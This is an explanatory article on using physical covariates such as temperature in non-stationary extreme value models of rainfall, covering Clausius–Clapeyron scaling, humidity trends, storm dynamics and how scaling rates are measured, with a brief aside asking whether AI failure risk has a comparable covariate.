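# Physical scaling relations as covariates for extremes: Clausius–Clapeyron rainfall scaling and whether AI has a counterpart

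## What a covariate does in a model of extremes

Extreme value statistics deals with events so rare that the record holds few or none of them. Engineers use it to size storm drains and draw floodplain maps, typically by estimating the rainfall that has a one percent chance of being exceeded at a given place in any year. Hydrologists call this amount a return level. The year's largest storm exceeds the return level with probability 1/T, where T is the return period in years. A storm at the one percent level is therefore called the "100-year storm", although two can occur in consecutive years.

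Estimating rare extremes is hard even in a steady climate, because it can mean estimating a 100-year storm from 40 years of rain gauge data. The US National Weather Service's *Analysis of Impact of Nonstationary Climate on NOAA Atlas 14 Estimates* (2022) lists the need for estimates at return periods far longer than the available records among the field's primary problems. A changing climate makes the task harder. Atlas 14, the set of design rainfalls that the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) publishes, assumes that past and future storms follow one fixed distribution. The UK government's *Rapid evidence assessment of non-stationarity in sources of UK flooding* found the same assumption behind British estimates of extreme rain, river flow, waves and storm surge, with mean sea level the only routine exception.

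If the distribution changes over time, part of the record describes a climate that no longer exists. One remedy is to let the parameters of the statistical model depend on a covariate, a measured quantity such as air temperature. Temperature is the natural candidate for rainfall because saturated air holds about seven percent more water vapour per degree of warming. Estimates of the chance of serious AI failures also have to be made from a short record under shifting conditions, and it is an open question whether any measured quantity could serve as the covariate there.

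### The largest storm of the year

Take a rain gauge, keep the largest daily total from each year and discard the rest. Extreme value theory predicts what distribution these annual maxima should roughly follow, by a result that resembles the central limit theorem. That theorem explains why averages of many independent draws tend towards the bell curve. Maxima have a limit of their own. As Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*, set out, for most well-known distributions the largest of many independent draws, once shifted and rescaled, approaches the generalized extreme value distribution (GEV). The GEV gives the probability that the year's largest storm stays at or below x:

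F(x) = exp{ −[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ) }

Days of rain are neither independent nor alike across the seasons, so for rainfall this is an approximation. Some such assumption is unavoidable, though. Beyond the largest observation there are no data, and Engelke and colleagues point out that no statistical guarantee is possible there without added assumptions. Setting F(x) equal to 1 − 1/T and solving for x gives the return level:

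z(T) = μ + (σ/ξ) · { [−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1 }

The location parameter μ sets the position of the distribution, and the year's largest storm exceeds μ in about 63 years out of 100. Raising μ by 10 millimetres raises every return level by 10 millimetres. The scale parameter σ sets how much the largest storm varies from year to year. It multiplies the second term of the return-level formula, so a larger σ raises the 100-year storm by more than the 10-year storm.

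The shape parameter ξ controls the far tail. If ξ is negative, storm rainfall has an upper limit of μ − σ/ξ. If ξ is zero, the tail thins out exponentially and the return-level formula becomes μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)]. If ξ is positive, the tail thins out much more slowly and has no upper limit. The table shows how far the return level is above μ, in units of σ.

| Shape ξ | 2-year level | 100-year level | 1000-year level |
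|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.36 | 3.69 | 4.99 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 5.84 | 9.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 7.55 | 14.90 |

The shape parameter ξ hardly matters at the two-year level, but raising it from 0 to 0.2 more than doubles the distance at the 1000-year level. This sensitivity is a problem because ordinary storms, though plentiful, provide little information about ξ. *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* (Chen and Zhou, 2026) calls the index of tail shape the hardest feature of the tail to estimate, and builds its regression so that covariates change the tail's scale but not its shape. Rainfall modelers commonly make the same choice.

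### Parameters that move

In a stationary model μ, σ and ξ are constants. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, described stationarity as the idea that natural systems fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability, and argued that water managers could no longer build on it. In a non-stationary model at least one parameter changes with time or with a covariate x:

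μ(t) = μ₀ + μ₁ · x(t)

The scale usually gets a similar line, often for its logarithm so that σ stays positive. NOAA (2025) provides an official example in its Montana pilot for Atlas 15, the successor to Atlas 14. There the location is a constant, times the local average of the annual maxima, times a factor of one plus a slope multiplied by the global temperature anomaly. The scale has the same form with its own constant and slope. The shape stays fixed through time, because outliers disturb it so easily. (NOAA writes ξ with the opposite sign to the one used above.)

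When the parameters change, so does the size of the 100-year storm. An engineer has to choose between the one percent storm for 1950, the one for today and the one for a world two degrees warmer. The meaning of the return period, T, also becomes ambiguous. In a stationary climate, T is both the inverse of the yearly probability and the average wait for the next exceedance, but the two differ if the probability changes during the wait. It is therefore safer to define T by the yearly probability.

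The simplest choice of x is calendar time, which means fitting a straight line through the maxima and extending it. But the planet has not warmed along a straight line, so an analyst using calendar time may need to fit a curve and choose its form. *Quantile-based bias correction and uncertainty quantification of extreme event attribution statements* (2016) recommends the simpler approach of entering a physically based covariate linearly. The fitted trend then curves over time wherever the covariate does.

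### Why a short record makes a weak trend

Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to n independent yearly maxima that scatter about it with standard deviation s. The standard error of the total change over the record is close to s·√(12/n), or 0.63 s for 30 years. If, for illustration, s is a third of the average maximum, the change over 30 years would have to reach about 42 percent to exceed two standard errors. With 100 years of data, the threshold is still about 23 percent, so a change of seven percent could not be distinguished from the scatter. A change in the 100-year level would be harder to detect than this change in the average of the maxima.

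An analyst can miss a real trend or mistake chance for one. In *Climate is changing, everything is flowing, stationarity is immortal*, Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015) built an artificial series that averages 1.8 for its first 70 steps and 3.5 for the next 30. An analyst who saw only those 100 values might well fit a permanent shift. Over 1000 steps, however, the series jumps up and down at irregular intervals. The process behind it draws a level at random, holds it for 50 steps on average before drawing another, and adds a little noise. These rules never change, so the process is stationary. The unexplained variance is 0.04 if the analyst treats the jumps as a known function of time, and 0.38 if the analyst treats them as chance. Mistaking chance for a trend therefore understates the standard deviation of future values by a factor of about three. Analysts can make the same mistake with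 real records. Slater, Anderson and colleagues (2021) warn in *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* that a shift lasting 30 years may be a temporary departure in a 100-year record, or a product of the dates at which the analysis starts and stops.

The opposite error is to miss a trend that exists. *Extreme Value Statistics of the Total Energy in an Intermediate Complexity Model* imposed a slow, known trend on a simulated atmospheric jet. The best fit to 100 yearly maxima, which is more than most rain gauges have, was a stationary model, and its extrapolation was completely wrong. Fits to 500 or 1000 maxima mostly agreed with the estimate from 2000 maxima.

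Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2015), in *On Critiques of "Stationarity is Dead"*, emphasize this second error. They argue that because warming gives a reason to expect a trend and a water system has to last for decades, a significance test that fails to find one offers little reassurance. They want estimates that combine climate theory, models, data and expert opinion, and do not claim that the record alone could identify the trend.

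Replacing calendar time with a better covariate does not by itself fix the weakness. Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin (2025), in *Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall*, tested three models on 181 gauges along the western Gulf Coast, fitting each model to alternate years and scoring it on the rest. One model treated every gauge separately and let the location and scale at each follow the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, a sensible proxy for long-term warming. Some of its fits therefore used only 15 years of data, and it did worst on every score. At the 100-year level its error score was 0.151, against 0.103 for a stationary model that pooled information between neighbouring gauges and 0.102 for a non-stationary model that also pooled.

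The comparison does not show how much non-stationarity alone hurt performance, because the test included no stationary model fitted to each gauge separately. But the unpooled model's fitted slopes differed substantially even between nearby gauges, which is hard to attribute to climate. A slope estimated from a handful of maxima is unreliable whatever the covariate, so it matters a great deal where the slope comes from.

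### Four properties of a physical covariate

A covariate is physical, in the sense that matters for extrapolation, if it has four properties:

1. Its slope comes from something other than the record of extremes, such as a law of physics or a separate body of measurements.
2. The slope holds across places and periods.
3. Scientists can measure the covariate, and project it, without using the extremes.
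4. Scientists know the limits of the relation: the range and the conditions within which it holds.

The main statistical benefit comes from taking the slope from outside the data. Montanari and Koutsoyiannis (2014), in *Modeling and Mitigating Natural Hazards*, explain that a non-stationary model that captures the change properly reduces bias, but its extra parameters increase the variance of the estimates. A slope fixed in advance adds no parameter to estimate, so it can reduce bias without increasing the variance, if the slope is right. An analyst who is less sure can give the slope a plausible range and let the data narrow it. Ragno, AghaKouchak and colleagues (2019), in *A generalized framework for process-informed nonstationary extreme value analysis*, add that physical information can keep a data-driven fit from producing unrealistic values when extrapolated. They also repeat the hydrologist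 Nicholas Matalas's distinction between "real (physical)" trends, which have an explanation, and "perceived (statistical)" ones.

If the same slope holds everywhere, the analyst can pool gauges and extrapolate to a climate that no gauge has yet recorded. Projecting temperature independently splits the original question into two easier ones: how storms depend on temperature, and how warm it will get. NOAA's pilot did this, estimating future rainfall both at given levels of global warming and by decade under two emissions scenarios. A revised emissions outlook would change the dates but not the rainfall estimated for two degrees of warming. (For now, the full release will not include future estimates; Smith (2025) describes a single volume of present-day estimates, still made with a non-stationary method.) Montanari and Koutsoyiannis warn that if projections are unreliable, both bias and variance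 grow, and a stationary model may do better.

*Stationarity is undead* (2015) points out that using a non-stationary model means assuming that the fitted pattern of change will hold for a structure's whole design life, which may be 50 years for a culvert. An analyst who knows the conditions under which a relation breaks down can check whether the climate is projected to reach them within that time.

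Calendar time is an easy covariate to project, but no physical law fixes how many millimetres extreme rainfall should change per year. The fitted slope varies with the gauge and with the first year of the record, and the date alone gives no reason to expect the trend to change in any particular year.

Many covariates fall in between. The Atlas 15 pilot uses a physical covariate, global temperature, which can be measured and projected, but NOAA estimated its slopes statistically, from the annual maxima themselves. For some problems, no good covariate is available. Campbell, Grolmusova and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing Extreme Rainfall via a Geometric Framework*, remark that meaningful covariates are hard to identify because the weather behind extreme rain is so complex. Their model of rainfall in the eastern United States relies mostly on trends in time, the seasonal cycle and the rain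 of the previous three days.

Some hydrologists dispute non-stationary models. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari (2015), in *Negligent killing of scientific concepts*, accept such a model only if the change can be predicted deterministically. They argue that a pattern in a short record may be chance, and that extrapolating it would hide uncertainty. A known mechanism can meet their condition because it lets us deduce how the parameters will change before looking at the extremes.

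## Why seven percent more vapour can mean seven percent more rain

Three steps connect warming to heavier rain. Warmer air saturates at a higher vapour content, the actual vapour content rises with that limit, and storms turn the extra vapour into extra rain. Thermodynamics determines the size of the first step almost exactly, without any rainfall data. The other two steps depend on assumptions about humidity and air motion, so an analyst who uses seven percent as the slope of a covariate also makes those assumptions.

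### Temperature and saturation

In a sealed container half full of water, with only water vapour above the liquid, molecules with enough energy escape from the liquid while vapour molecules strike the surface and rejoin it. Vapour builds up until the two flows balance, and its pressure at that point is the saturation vapour pressure, e. In warmer water more molecules have enough energy to escape, so the flows balance at a higher pressure. Adding air would hardly change that pressure. The usual phrase that warm air "holds" more water is therefore slightly misleading, because the limit depends on temperature and almost not at all on the air.

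The slope follows from the condition for equilibrium. Liquid and vapour can coexist only if a kilogram of water has the same Gibbs free energy in either form, since otherwise water would keep passing into the form with less of it. A small change in temperature and pressure alters the free energy of a kilogram by −s·dT + v·de, where s is its entropy and v its volume. Liquid and vapour stay in balance only if this change is the same for both, which means that

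de/dT = (s_vapour − s_liquid) / (v_vapour − v_liquid)

Evaporating a kilogram of water at temperature T takes an amount of heat L, the latent heat of vaporization, and raises the water's entropy by L/T. That gives the numerator. Two approximations simplify the denominator. Vapour at 10 °C takes up about 100,000 times the volume of the same mass of liquid, so the liquid's volume is negligible. And at such low pressure vapour behaves very nearly as an ideal gas, for which v = RT/e. The result is the Clausius–Clapeyron relation:

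d ln(e)/dT = L/(R T²)

The left side is the fractional increase in saturation vapour pressure per degree. On the right, T is the absolute temperature in kelvins (not the return period), L is about 2.5 million joules per kilogram, and R, the gas constant for water vapour, is 461.5 joules per kilogram per kelvin. At the freezing point, 273 kelvins, the right side is 0.073, or 7.3 percent per degree.

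Émile Clapeyron published an early form of the relation in 1834, and Rudolf Clausius refined it in 1850. Every number in it comes from laboratory measurements. Held and Soden (2006) start with this relation in their account of the changing water cycle, *Robust Responses of the Hydrological Cycle to Global Warming*. They reason that if a doubling of carbon dioxide warms the lower atmosphere by three degrees, saturation vapour pressure there rises by about 20 percent.

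For everyday calculations meteorologists often use an empirical curve, the August–Roche–Magnus formula, with T now in degrees Celsius:

e(T) = 610.94 · exp[17.625 T/(243.04 + T)] pascals

The formula is within about a quarter of a percent of tabulated values between 0 and 35 °C. The derivative of its logarithm gives the fractional rate of increase, 4283.6/(243.04 + T)². The last column of the table gives the increase over a whole degree, which is slightly larger because the growth compounds.

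| Temperature | Saturation vapour pressure | Rate per degree | Increase over the next full degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C | 611 Pa | 7.3% | 7.5% |
| 10 °C | 1226 Pa | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| 20 °C | 2333 Pa | 6.2% | 6.4% |
| 30 °C | 4237 Pa | 5.7% | 5.9% |

Seven percent is a rounded figure. The actual rate falls as the air warms, from seven percent per degree near 4 °C to six percent at 24 °C. Hydrologists generally quote 6 to 7 percent per degree and call it the Clausius–Clapeyron (CC) rate. The rounding matters most in hot places and for large changes. Warming from 25 to 28 °C raises saturation vapour pressure by 19 percent, whereas compounding seven percent three times would give 23 percent.

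### Saturation and the vapour actually present

Saturation is a ceiling, and most air is below it. Relative humidity, h, is the ratio of the actual vapour pressure to the saturation value. The actual vapour pressure is therefore h times e, and its growth per degree has two parts:

growth of vapour = L/(R T²) + d ln(h)/dT

Vapour rises at the CC rate only if the second part is zero, which means relative humidity stays constant as the climate warms. Even a small departure from this assumption changes the rate. If relative humidity fell from 70 to 69.3 percent with one degree of warming, a loss of one percent of its value, vapour would grow by six percent instead of seven.

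Using the dew point avoids the assumption that relative humidity stays constant. The dew point is the temperature at which air becomes saturated if it cools at constant pressure, so it measures how much vapour the air holds. Air at 20 °C and 60 percent relative humidity has a vapour pressure of 1400 pascals and a dew point of 12.0 °C. If that air warms to 21 °C without gaining water, its relative humidity falls to 56 percent and its dew point stays at 12.0 °C. If it gains enough water to stay at 60 percent, its dew point rises to 12.9 °C. At ordinary surface temperatures, each additional degree of dew point means roughly six to seven percent more vapour, regardless of relative humidity. *Scaling and responses of extreme hourly precipitation in three climate experiments* (Lenderink, de Vries and colleagues, 2021) therefore relates hourly rain to dew point. Projecting the dew point from a temperature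 forecast alone still requires an assumption about relative humidity.

Relative humidity should change little over most of the globe as the climate warms. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, much of the air last reached saturation somewhere colder and has carried the same amount of vapour since. Its relative humidity therefore depends on the ratio of the saturation value at that colder place to the saturation value where the air is now. If both places warm equally, both values rise by similar percentages and the ratio barely changes. *On the relative humidity of the atmosphere* (2025) works through this argument and finds a slight increase. For example, suppose air last saturated at 260 kelvins and has since sunk and warmed to 280. The Clausius–Clapeyron relation gives growth of 8.0 percent per degree at the first temperature and 6.9 percent at the second, so one degree of warming would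 raise a relative humidity of 40 percent to about 40.4. The argument assumes that the warming is uniform and that air keeps following the same paths, and neither is quite true of real climate change.

Climate models and satellites both support the expectation at the global scale. Held and Soden compared the first and last 20 years of the 21st century in 20 climate models and found that the total vapour in the column of air above the surface rose by about 7.5 percent per degree of global surface warming. In *Advances in understanding large-scale responses of the water cycle to climate change*, Allan, Barlow and colleagues found a rise of 6.8 percent (± 0.4) per degree in satellite measurements from 1988 to 2014. Much of the satellite signal comes from differences between warm and cool years rather than from the long-term trend, but it does rule out large year-to-year changes in global relative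 humidity. The column total can rise a little faster than vapour near the ground because the air higher up is colder and, in the tropics, also warms more.

*Water Cycle Changes*, a chapter of the sixth assessment by the UN climate panel (IPCC), describes constant relative humidity as approximately true globally but not necessarily regionally, and projects that vapour will increase more slowly over land. The main reason is that much of the moisture over the continents comes from the oceans, which warm less than the continents do, so it does not increase enough to keep relative humidity constant over land.

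A short calculation shows how large the shortfall might be. *Radiative and Dynamical Controls on the Land-Ocean Warming Contrast in Climate Models* (2026) describes a theory by the climate scientists Michael Byrne and Paul O'Gorman, who combined the heat in surface air with the latent heat in its vapour. They argued that warming raises this total equally over land and ocean:

c·ΔT_land + L·Δq_land = c·ΔT_ocean + L·Δq_ocean

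Here c is the heat capacity of air, 1005 joules per kilogram per degree, and q is specific humidity, the mass of vapour in a kilogram of air. Suppose that ocean air at 18 °C contains 10 grams of vapour per kilogram and its relative humidity stays constant, and that land air always contains 70 percent as much vapour as ocean air. One degree of ocean warming then adds 0.63 grams per kilogram over the ocean and 0.44 grams over land. For the balance to hold, the land must warm by 1.47 degrees. Vapour over land therefore rises by 6.3 percent, or only 4.3 percent per degree of local warming, and relative humidity there falls by about three percent of its value.

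Simulations in *Dependence of convective precipitation extremes on near-surface relative humidity* (2024) are consistent with this picture. The modelers held the temperature of the air higher up nearly fixed and varied how strongly plants resist losing water. With more resistance, the air near the surface became drier, and rising air would have to climb higher to form cloud.

Observed relative humidity over land has fallen faster than in climate models. Allan and colleagues cite a fall of 0.4 to 0.8 percent per decade between 1996 and 2015. A climate model supplied with the observed sea temperatures produced a fall of only 0.05 to 0.25 percent per decade.

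The gap is widest in dry regions. In *Observed humidity trends in dry regions contradict climate models*, Simpson, McKinnon and colleagues (2023) examined the years 1980 to 2020. Across six states of the US Southwest, vapour pressure near the ground fell by 58 to 81 pascals, depending on the dataset. Nine in ten model runs gave a rise of between 14 and 104 pascals, and the largest fall in any run was 19. Rainfall also declined, which would dry the air, but the gap remained after the researchers allowed for that. They found the same mismatch in arid and semi-arid regions generally, and in more humid regions during the driest months. Vapour in the models increased at close to the CC rate over both wet and dry land, but observed vapour in dry regions did not.

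Heavy rain, though, depends on the humidity of the air feeding the storm, which may have come from far away. O'Gorman (2015), in *Precipitation Extremes Under Climate Change*, notes that extremes over land need not follow the local land temperature, because winds carry in vapour from the ocean, for instance in the long, narrow bands of moist air called atmospheric rivers. A drying trend in a region's average air is a reason for caution about using local temperature as the covariate, but it does not show that the region's worst storms have less water available.

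### Vapour and rain

Moist air produces no rain until something lifts it. Rising air expands as the pressure around it drops, and the expansion cools it. Once the air is saturated, any further cooling makes vapour condense. The condensation at each height therefore depends on how fast the air rises and how much its saturation humidity falls per metre of ascent. Adding this up through the depth of the storm, and allowing for water that never reaches the ground, gives the rain rate:

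P ≈ ε · ∫ ρ · w · (−dq_s/dz) dz

Here ρ is the density of the air, w the updraught speed, q_s the saturation specific humidity and z the height. The precipitation efficiency, ε, is the ratio of rain at the surface to net condensation in the column above it. q_s decreases with height along a moist adiabat, the temperature profile of saturated air that rises without exchanging heat with its surroundings.

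The formula gives sensible amounts of rain for round-number inputs. For example, air with a density of one kilogram per cubic metre might rise at 10 centimetres per second through a layer five kilometres deep, with each kilogram of air losing two grams of vapour per kilometre. If all the condensed water falls out, the rain comes to 3.6 millimetres an hour, or 86 millimetres over a day of ascent. Doubling the updraught speed would double the rain without any change in temperature.

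A change in extreme rain can therefore come from three sources, and O'Gorman separates them as follows:

change in rain ≈ thermodynamic part + dynamic part + change in efficiency

The thermodynamic part comes from dq_s/dz, which depends only on temperature and pressure, and the dynamic part comes from w. *Moisture Budgets and Circulation Analogs* (2026) makes a similar division using the total moisture flowing into a region, but cautions that the division is not exact because changes in humidity can also have dynamic causes, such as a shift in the wind that brings in moister air.

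The simplest case for seven percent follows one kilogram of air through a storm. It enters near the ground, almost saturated, and leaves near the top of the storm, where the cold has removed nearly all its vapour. Each kilogram thus gives up almost everything it brought in. If M is the mass of air entering the storm per square metre per second and q_base is the vapour in each kilogram of it, then

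P ≈ ε · M · q_base

With M and ε fixed, rain grows by the same percentage as the vapour near the ground, which is the CC rate.

The percentage increase in condensation varies with height. O'Gorman and Schneider (2009), in *The physical basis for increases in precipitation extremes*, calculated how condensation responds to warming at a single level, with a temperature of 280 kelvins and a pressure of 800 hectopascals (roughly two kilometres up). Saturation humidity there increases by 6.9 percent per degree, but condensation for a given ascent increases by only 2.9 percent. This is because warmer saturated air condenses more water and so releases more latent heat, which makes the air cool less as it climbs. Some of the additional vapour therefore condenses higher up, where the percentage increase is correspondingly larger. Condensation in the whole column can increase at close to the CC rate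 if the air keeps rising far enough, but the increase is smaller if the ascent is concentrated at low levels.

Extreme rain therefore rises at the CC rate under these conditions:

1. The air entering the storm keeps its relative humidity, and warms by as much as the temperature that serves as the covariate.
2. Updraughts keep the same speed at each height.
3. The air enters near the ground and rises through a deep column whose temperatures follow a moist adiabat.
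4. The same share of the condensed water reaches the surface.
5. For totals over an hour or a day, the rain lasts as long as before.

These are sufficient conditions, not necessary ones, since departures from two of them could cancel.

O'Gorman and Schneider tested the role of updraughts in 11 climate models. In each model, they compared the daily rainfall exceeded on one day in a thousand at the end of the 20th century with that at the end of the 21st. They then predicted the change from temperature and updraughts together, and again from temperature alone. The calculation using both reproduced the simulated changes in every model except one outlier. Temperature alone worked well poleward of 30 degrees latitude but failed in the tropics. The increase in tropical extremes ranged from 1.3 to 30 percent per degree of tropical warming, because updraughts strengthened in some models and weakened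 in others.

This test supports the formula, but we can learn little about real storms from the tropical spread. The grid of a global climate model is too coarse to contain individual thunderstorms, so models approximate them with different rules. O'Gorman and Schneider concluded that these models could not reliably predict changes in tropical extremes.

The same simulations show why the choice of vapour measure matters. At 60 degrees north, the median model gave six percent more extreme rain per degree of global warming but ten percent more vapour in the column, so assuming that rain follows total vapour would overestimate the increase by more than half. Extreme rain followed vapour near the surface more closely, though how closely depended on the height at which O'Gorman and Schneider evaluated it. The slower cooling of rising air did the most to limit the increase in extreme rain, reducing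 it by about 3.4 percentage points per degree when averaged over the globe.

The calculation also depends on the temperature on the day of the storm. In middle and high latitudes, extreme rain tends to fall when the air is warmer than usual, by up to five degrees at a height of about four kilometres. Storms there can draw their air from closer to the equator, where the average temperature may be changing at a different rate. In the simulations, this changed the result by only about half a percentage point per degree globally, but by more in some seasons at high latitudes.

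O'Gorman reviews a more direct check on tropical storms, using simulations with a grid fine enough to represent storm clouds, over a small area without large-scale winds. At surface temperatures like those of today's tropics, extreme rain increased at close to the CC rate. Updraughts strengthened with warming, but mostly in the upper part of the storm, where the cold air contains little vapour to condense. The result was the same when the storms formed a squall line. Below a surface temperature of about 22 °C, however, precipitation efficiency could change substantially with warming, and the rate depended on whether the modelers counted rain over short or long periods. So even in these idealized simulations, extreme rain follows the CC rate only under certain conditions.

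For the large storms of middle latitudes there is a separate argument that updraughts should hold fairly steady. One might expect the additional latent heat to drive air upward faster. But warming can also make the atmosphere more stable, so that rising air meets more resistance. O'Gorman examines the balance with a standard equation for large-scale vertical motion on a rotating planet. When the rising air is saturated and close to a moist adiabat, the heating and the resistance nearly cancel. Over a broad enough region what remains is

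f² · ∂²ω/∂p² ≈ forcing by large-scale winds and temperature contrasts

where f measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, p is pressure and ω is the vertical velocity in terms of pressure. Latent heat no longer appears, so the updraught changes only if the large-scale forcing does, and O'Gorman expects fairly modest changes in that. The equation is too simple for exact numbers. It nevertheless explains why temperature alone was enough to predict the extratropical changes in the models. In a thunderstorm, which is far smaller, rotation imposes much less control, and stronger updraughts there are one candidate explanation for rates above seven percent.

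### Why average rain rises more slowly

If every storm gave seven percent more rain per degree of warming and storms stayed as frequent, the world's total rainfall would also grow by seven percent per degree. Climate models project much less, with a median of 1.7 percent per degree in Held and Soden's comparison. The IPCC puts the response to temperature alone at 2 to 3 percent per degree, and the overall change at 1 to 3 percent.

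Energy sets this limit. When vapour condenses it releases the heat that evaporated it, and over time the atmosphere has to lose that heat by radiating it away. Averaged over the globe:

latent heat of rain = infrared cooling − absorbed sunlight − heat rising from the surface

The last term is the warmth that air picks up directly from the ground and sea. Global rainfall averages a little under three millimetres a day, and condensing that much water releases around 80 watts per square metre. Seven percent more rain would release between five and six watts more. A degree of warming increases the atmosphere's net cooling by only about two watts, which limits the increase in rain to 2 to 3 percent even though more vapour is available.

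Carbon dioxide lowers the total further by absorbing infrared radiation that would otherwise escape, so the atmosphere cools less even before the surface has warmed. Allan and colleagues show this with simulations in which the carbon dioxide concentration abruptly quadruples. In one model, global rain first drops by 4.5 percent and then climbs by 2.7 percent for each degree of warming. After four degrees of warming, the net gain is 6.3 percent, or about 1.6 percent per degree. Average rain therefore depends on the cause of the warming as well as its size, so temperature is a less complete covariate for average rain than it may be for extremes.

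Held and Soden inferred from this mismatch that the overturning of the atmosphere slows down as the climate warms. Global rainfall is roughly the mass of air that storms lift out of the lowest layer per unit of time, multiplied by the vapour in each kilogram. If vapour rises by seven percent per degree and rain by two, the mass of air lifted per unit of time has to fall by about five percent per degree. Vapour also stays aloft longer before it rains out.

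This budget does not limit individual storms. The storm in the example above, with 86 millimetres of rain in a day, releases about 2,500 watts per square metre, while the atmosphere loses only around 100 by radiation. Nearly all the heat stays in the air at first, and winds spread it over a much wider region that radiates it away later. The energy limit therefore applies to the combined rain of all storms over a long period. The overturning can slow because less air rises in total, even if the strongest updraughts do not weaken. If rain became seven percent more intense whenever it fell, while the total grew by 2.5 percent, it would have to rain about four percent less often.

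Yin, Gao and Porporato (2026), in *Scaling of Rainfall Intensity and Frequency with Rising Temperatures*, examined this trade-off between intensity and frequency in nearly 50,000 rain gauge records from around the world. The most probable change in intensity followed the CC rate. They attribute this to a combination of more moisture, stronger updraughts and the constraint imposed by the water balance between land and atmosphere. A measured rate near seven percent therefore fits the simple chain from temperature to vapour to rain, but it does not prove that air motion stayed the same.

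## How the rate is measured, and what the records show

Hydrologists use the word "scaling" for two different measurements. The day-to-day scaling rate is how much heavier extreme rain is on warm or moist days than on cool or dry ones within the present climate. The warming response is how the heaviest rain changes over decades as the planet warms. Visser, Wasko and colleagues (2021), in *Eliminating the Hook in Precipitation Temperature Scaling*, call the first "apparent scaling" and the second "climate scaling".

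An engineer designing a culvert for 2070 needs the warming response, but the day-to-day rate is much easier to measure. Temperature at one gauge can vary by 20 degrees within a year, while the global average has risen by less than two degrees since the 19th century.

### Annual maxima against global temperature

An analyst can measure the warming response by fitting a non-stationary GEV to the annual maxima at a gauge, with global mean temperature as the covariate. If the location parameter is 50 millimetres and rises by 3.5 millimetres per degree, the response is seven percent per degree. The record from a single gauge is too noisy for a reliable estimate, so the large studies take the median over thousands of gauges.

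Westra, Alexander and Zwiers (2013), in *Global increasing trends in annual maximum daily precipitation*, used 8,326 land stations, each with more than 30 years of data between 1900 and 2009. They fitted the GEV and also ran a Mann–Kendall test, which checks whether later values tend to exceed earlier ones without assuming a particular shape of trend. They found a median increase of between 5.9 and 7.7 percent per degree of global warming, depending on the method.

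Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A global, continental, and regional analysis of changes in extreme precipitation*, extended the data to 2018 and found increases at about two-thirds of stations. The global median increase was 6.6 percent per degree for the wettest day of the year (5–95 percent confidence interval 5.1 to 8.2) and 5.7 percent for the wettest five days (5.0 to 8.0). They found much the same median rate in records that ended between 2000 and 2009, but more stations had a statistically significant increase in the longer records. We would expect this of a real trend, because a chance trend would tend to fade as more years were added. In a follow-up that isolated the human influence on extreme rain, Sun, Zwiers and colleagues (2021) again found a global intensification consistent with about seven percent per degree.

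Chance could explain why a third of stations show no increase, even if extreme rain were increasing at all of them. Suppose that every gauge had the same true increase of seven percent over a 60-year record, and that the standard deviation of its annual maxima was a third of their mean. By the formula for a straight-line trend given earlier, the standard error of the change at each gauge would be about 15 percent. About 68 percent of gauges would then show an increase and the rest a decrease. The observed two-thirds is therefore compatible with a uniform response, although it does not prove one, and a falling trend at one gauge is weak evidence that extreme rain is declining there.

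The result also depends on whether the analyst uses global or land temperature. With the land–ocean warming ratio of 1.47 from the earlier worked example, one degree of global warming means about 1.3 degrees over land, so 6.6 percent per degree of global warming is equivalent to about 5.1 percent per degree of average land warming. An analyst who calculates the slope with one temperature and multiplies it by a change in the other will be off by nearly a third.

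### Sorting wet hours into bins

Records of hourly rain are generally shorter and sparser than daily ones, which makes the warming response of short downpours hard to estimate. This is a large part of the appeal of the day-to-day rate. The usual way to obtain it is binning. Ali, Fowler and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Quantifying the Uncertainty in Estimating Observed Scaling Rates*, applied it to 2,905 gauges in the United States as follows:

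1. Pair each hour of rain with that day's dew point, from a weather station less than 40 kilometres away and within 50 metres of the same altitude.
2. Keep only wet hours, with at least 2.5 millimetres of rain.
3. Sort these hours by dew point and divide them into 12 or 20 bins with equal numbers of hours.
4. In each bin, find the average dew point, T, and the 99th percentile of the rain, P99.
5. Leave out the lowest and highest bins, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of P99 in the others.

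The line and the rate are

ln(P99) = α + βT

rate = 100 · (e^β − 1) percent per degree

Taking the logarithm turns growth by a constant percentage into a straight line. If P99 is 12 millimetres an hour at a dew point of 10 °C and 23 at 20 °C, then β is ln(23/12)/10, or 0.065, and the rate is 6.7 percent per degree.

At a gauge with 100 wet hours a year, about one hour a year exceeds the 99th percentile for its bin. Using the resulting rate for a 100-year storm therefore assumes that rarer storms respond in the same way. The percentile is also a noisy estimate, because twelve years of data from such a gauge would put 100 hours in each of 12 bins, and the 99th percentile of 100 values is roughly the largest or second-largest.

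Quantile regression fits a line directly to all the wet hours, without bins, so that one percent of them lie above it. A method by the climate scientist Xuebin Zhang and co-workers also removes the effect of the seasons. It takes the largest hourly rain in the four wettest months of each year and fits a GEV whose location parameter depends on how far the dew point departs from its normal value for the month.

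Ali and colleagues measured how much such choices matter:

| Choice | Median rate per degree of dew point |
|---|---|
| Original data (gauges with a positive rate) | 5.3% |
| Same gauges after quality control | 6.2% |
| Gauge precision of 2.54 mm (475 gauges) | 6.6% |
| Gauge precision of 0.25 mm (same 475 gauges) | 7.8% |
| Binning, seasons left in | 6.2% |
| Zhang's method, seasons removed | 7.2% |

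Some of the errors were very large, such as one gauge's entry of 508 millimetres in an hour, well above the world record of 401. Extreme rain decreased with dew point at 2.5 percent of the gauges before quality control and at none afterwards. Gauge precision has a subtler effect. To make all the gauges comparable, earlier studies had added up small amounts until they reached 2.54 millimetres and assigned the total to a single hour, which changes both the number of wet hours and the amounts in them.

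Each of these choices moves the median by about one percentage point, so a rate of 6 percent at one set of gauges and 7.5 percent at another need not mean that the storms differ.

### Air temperature or dew point

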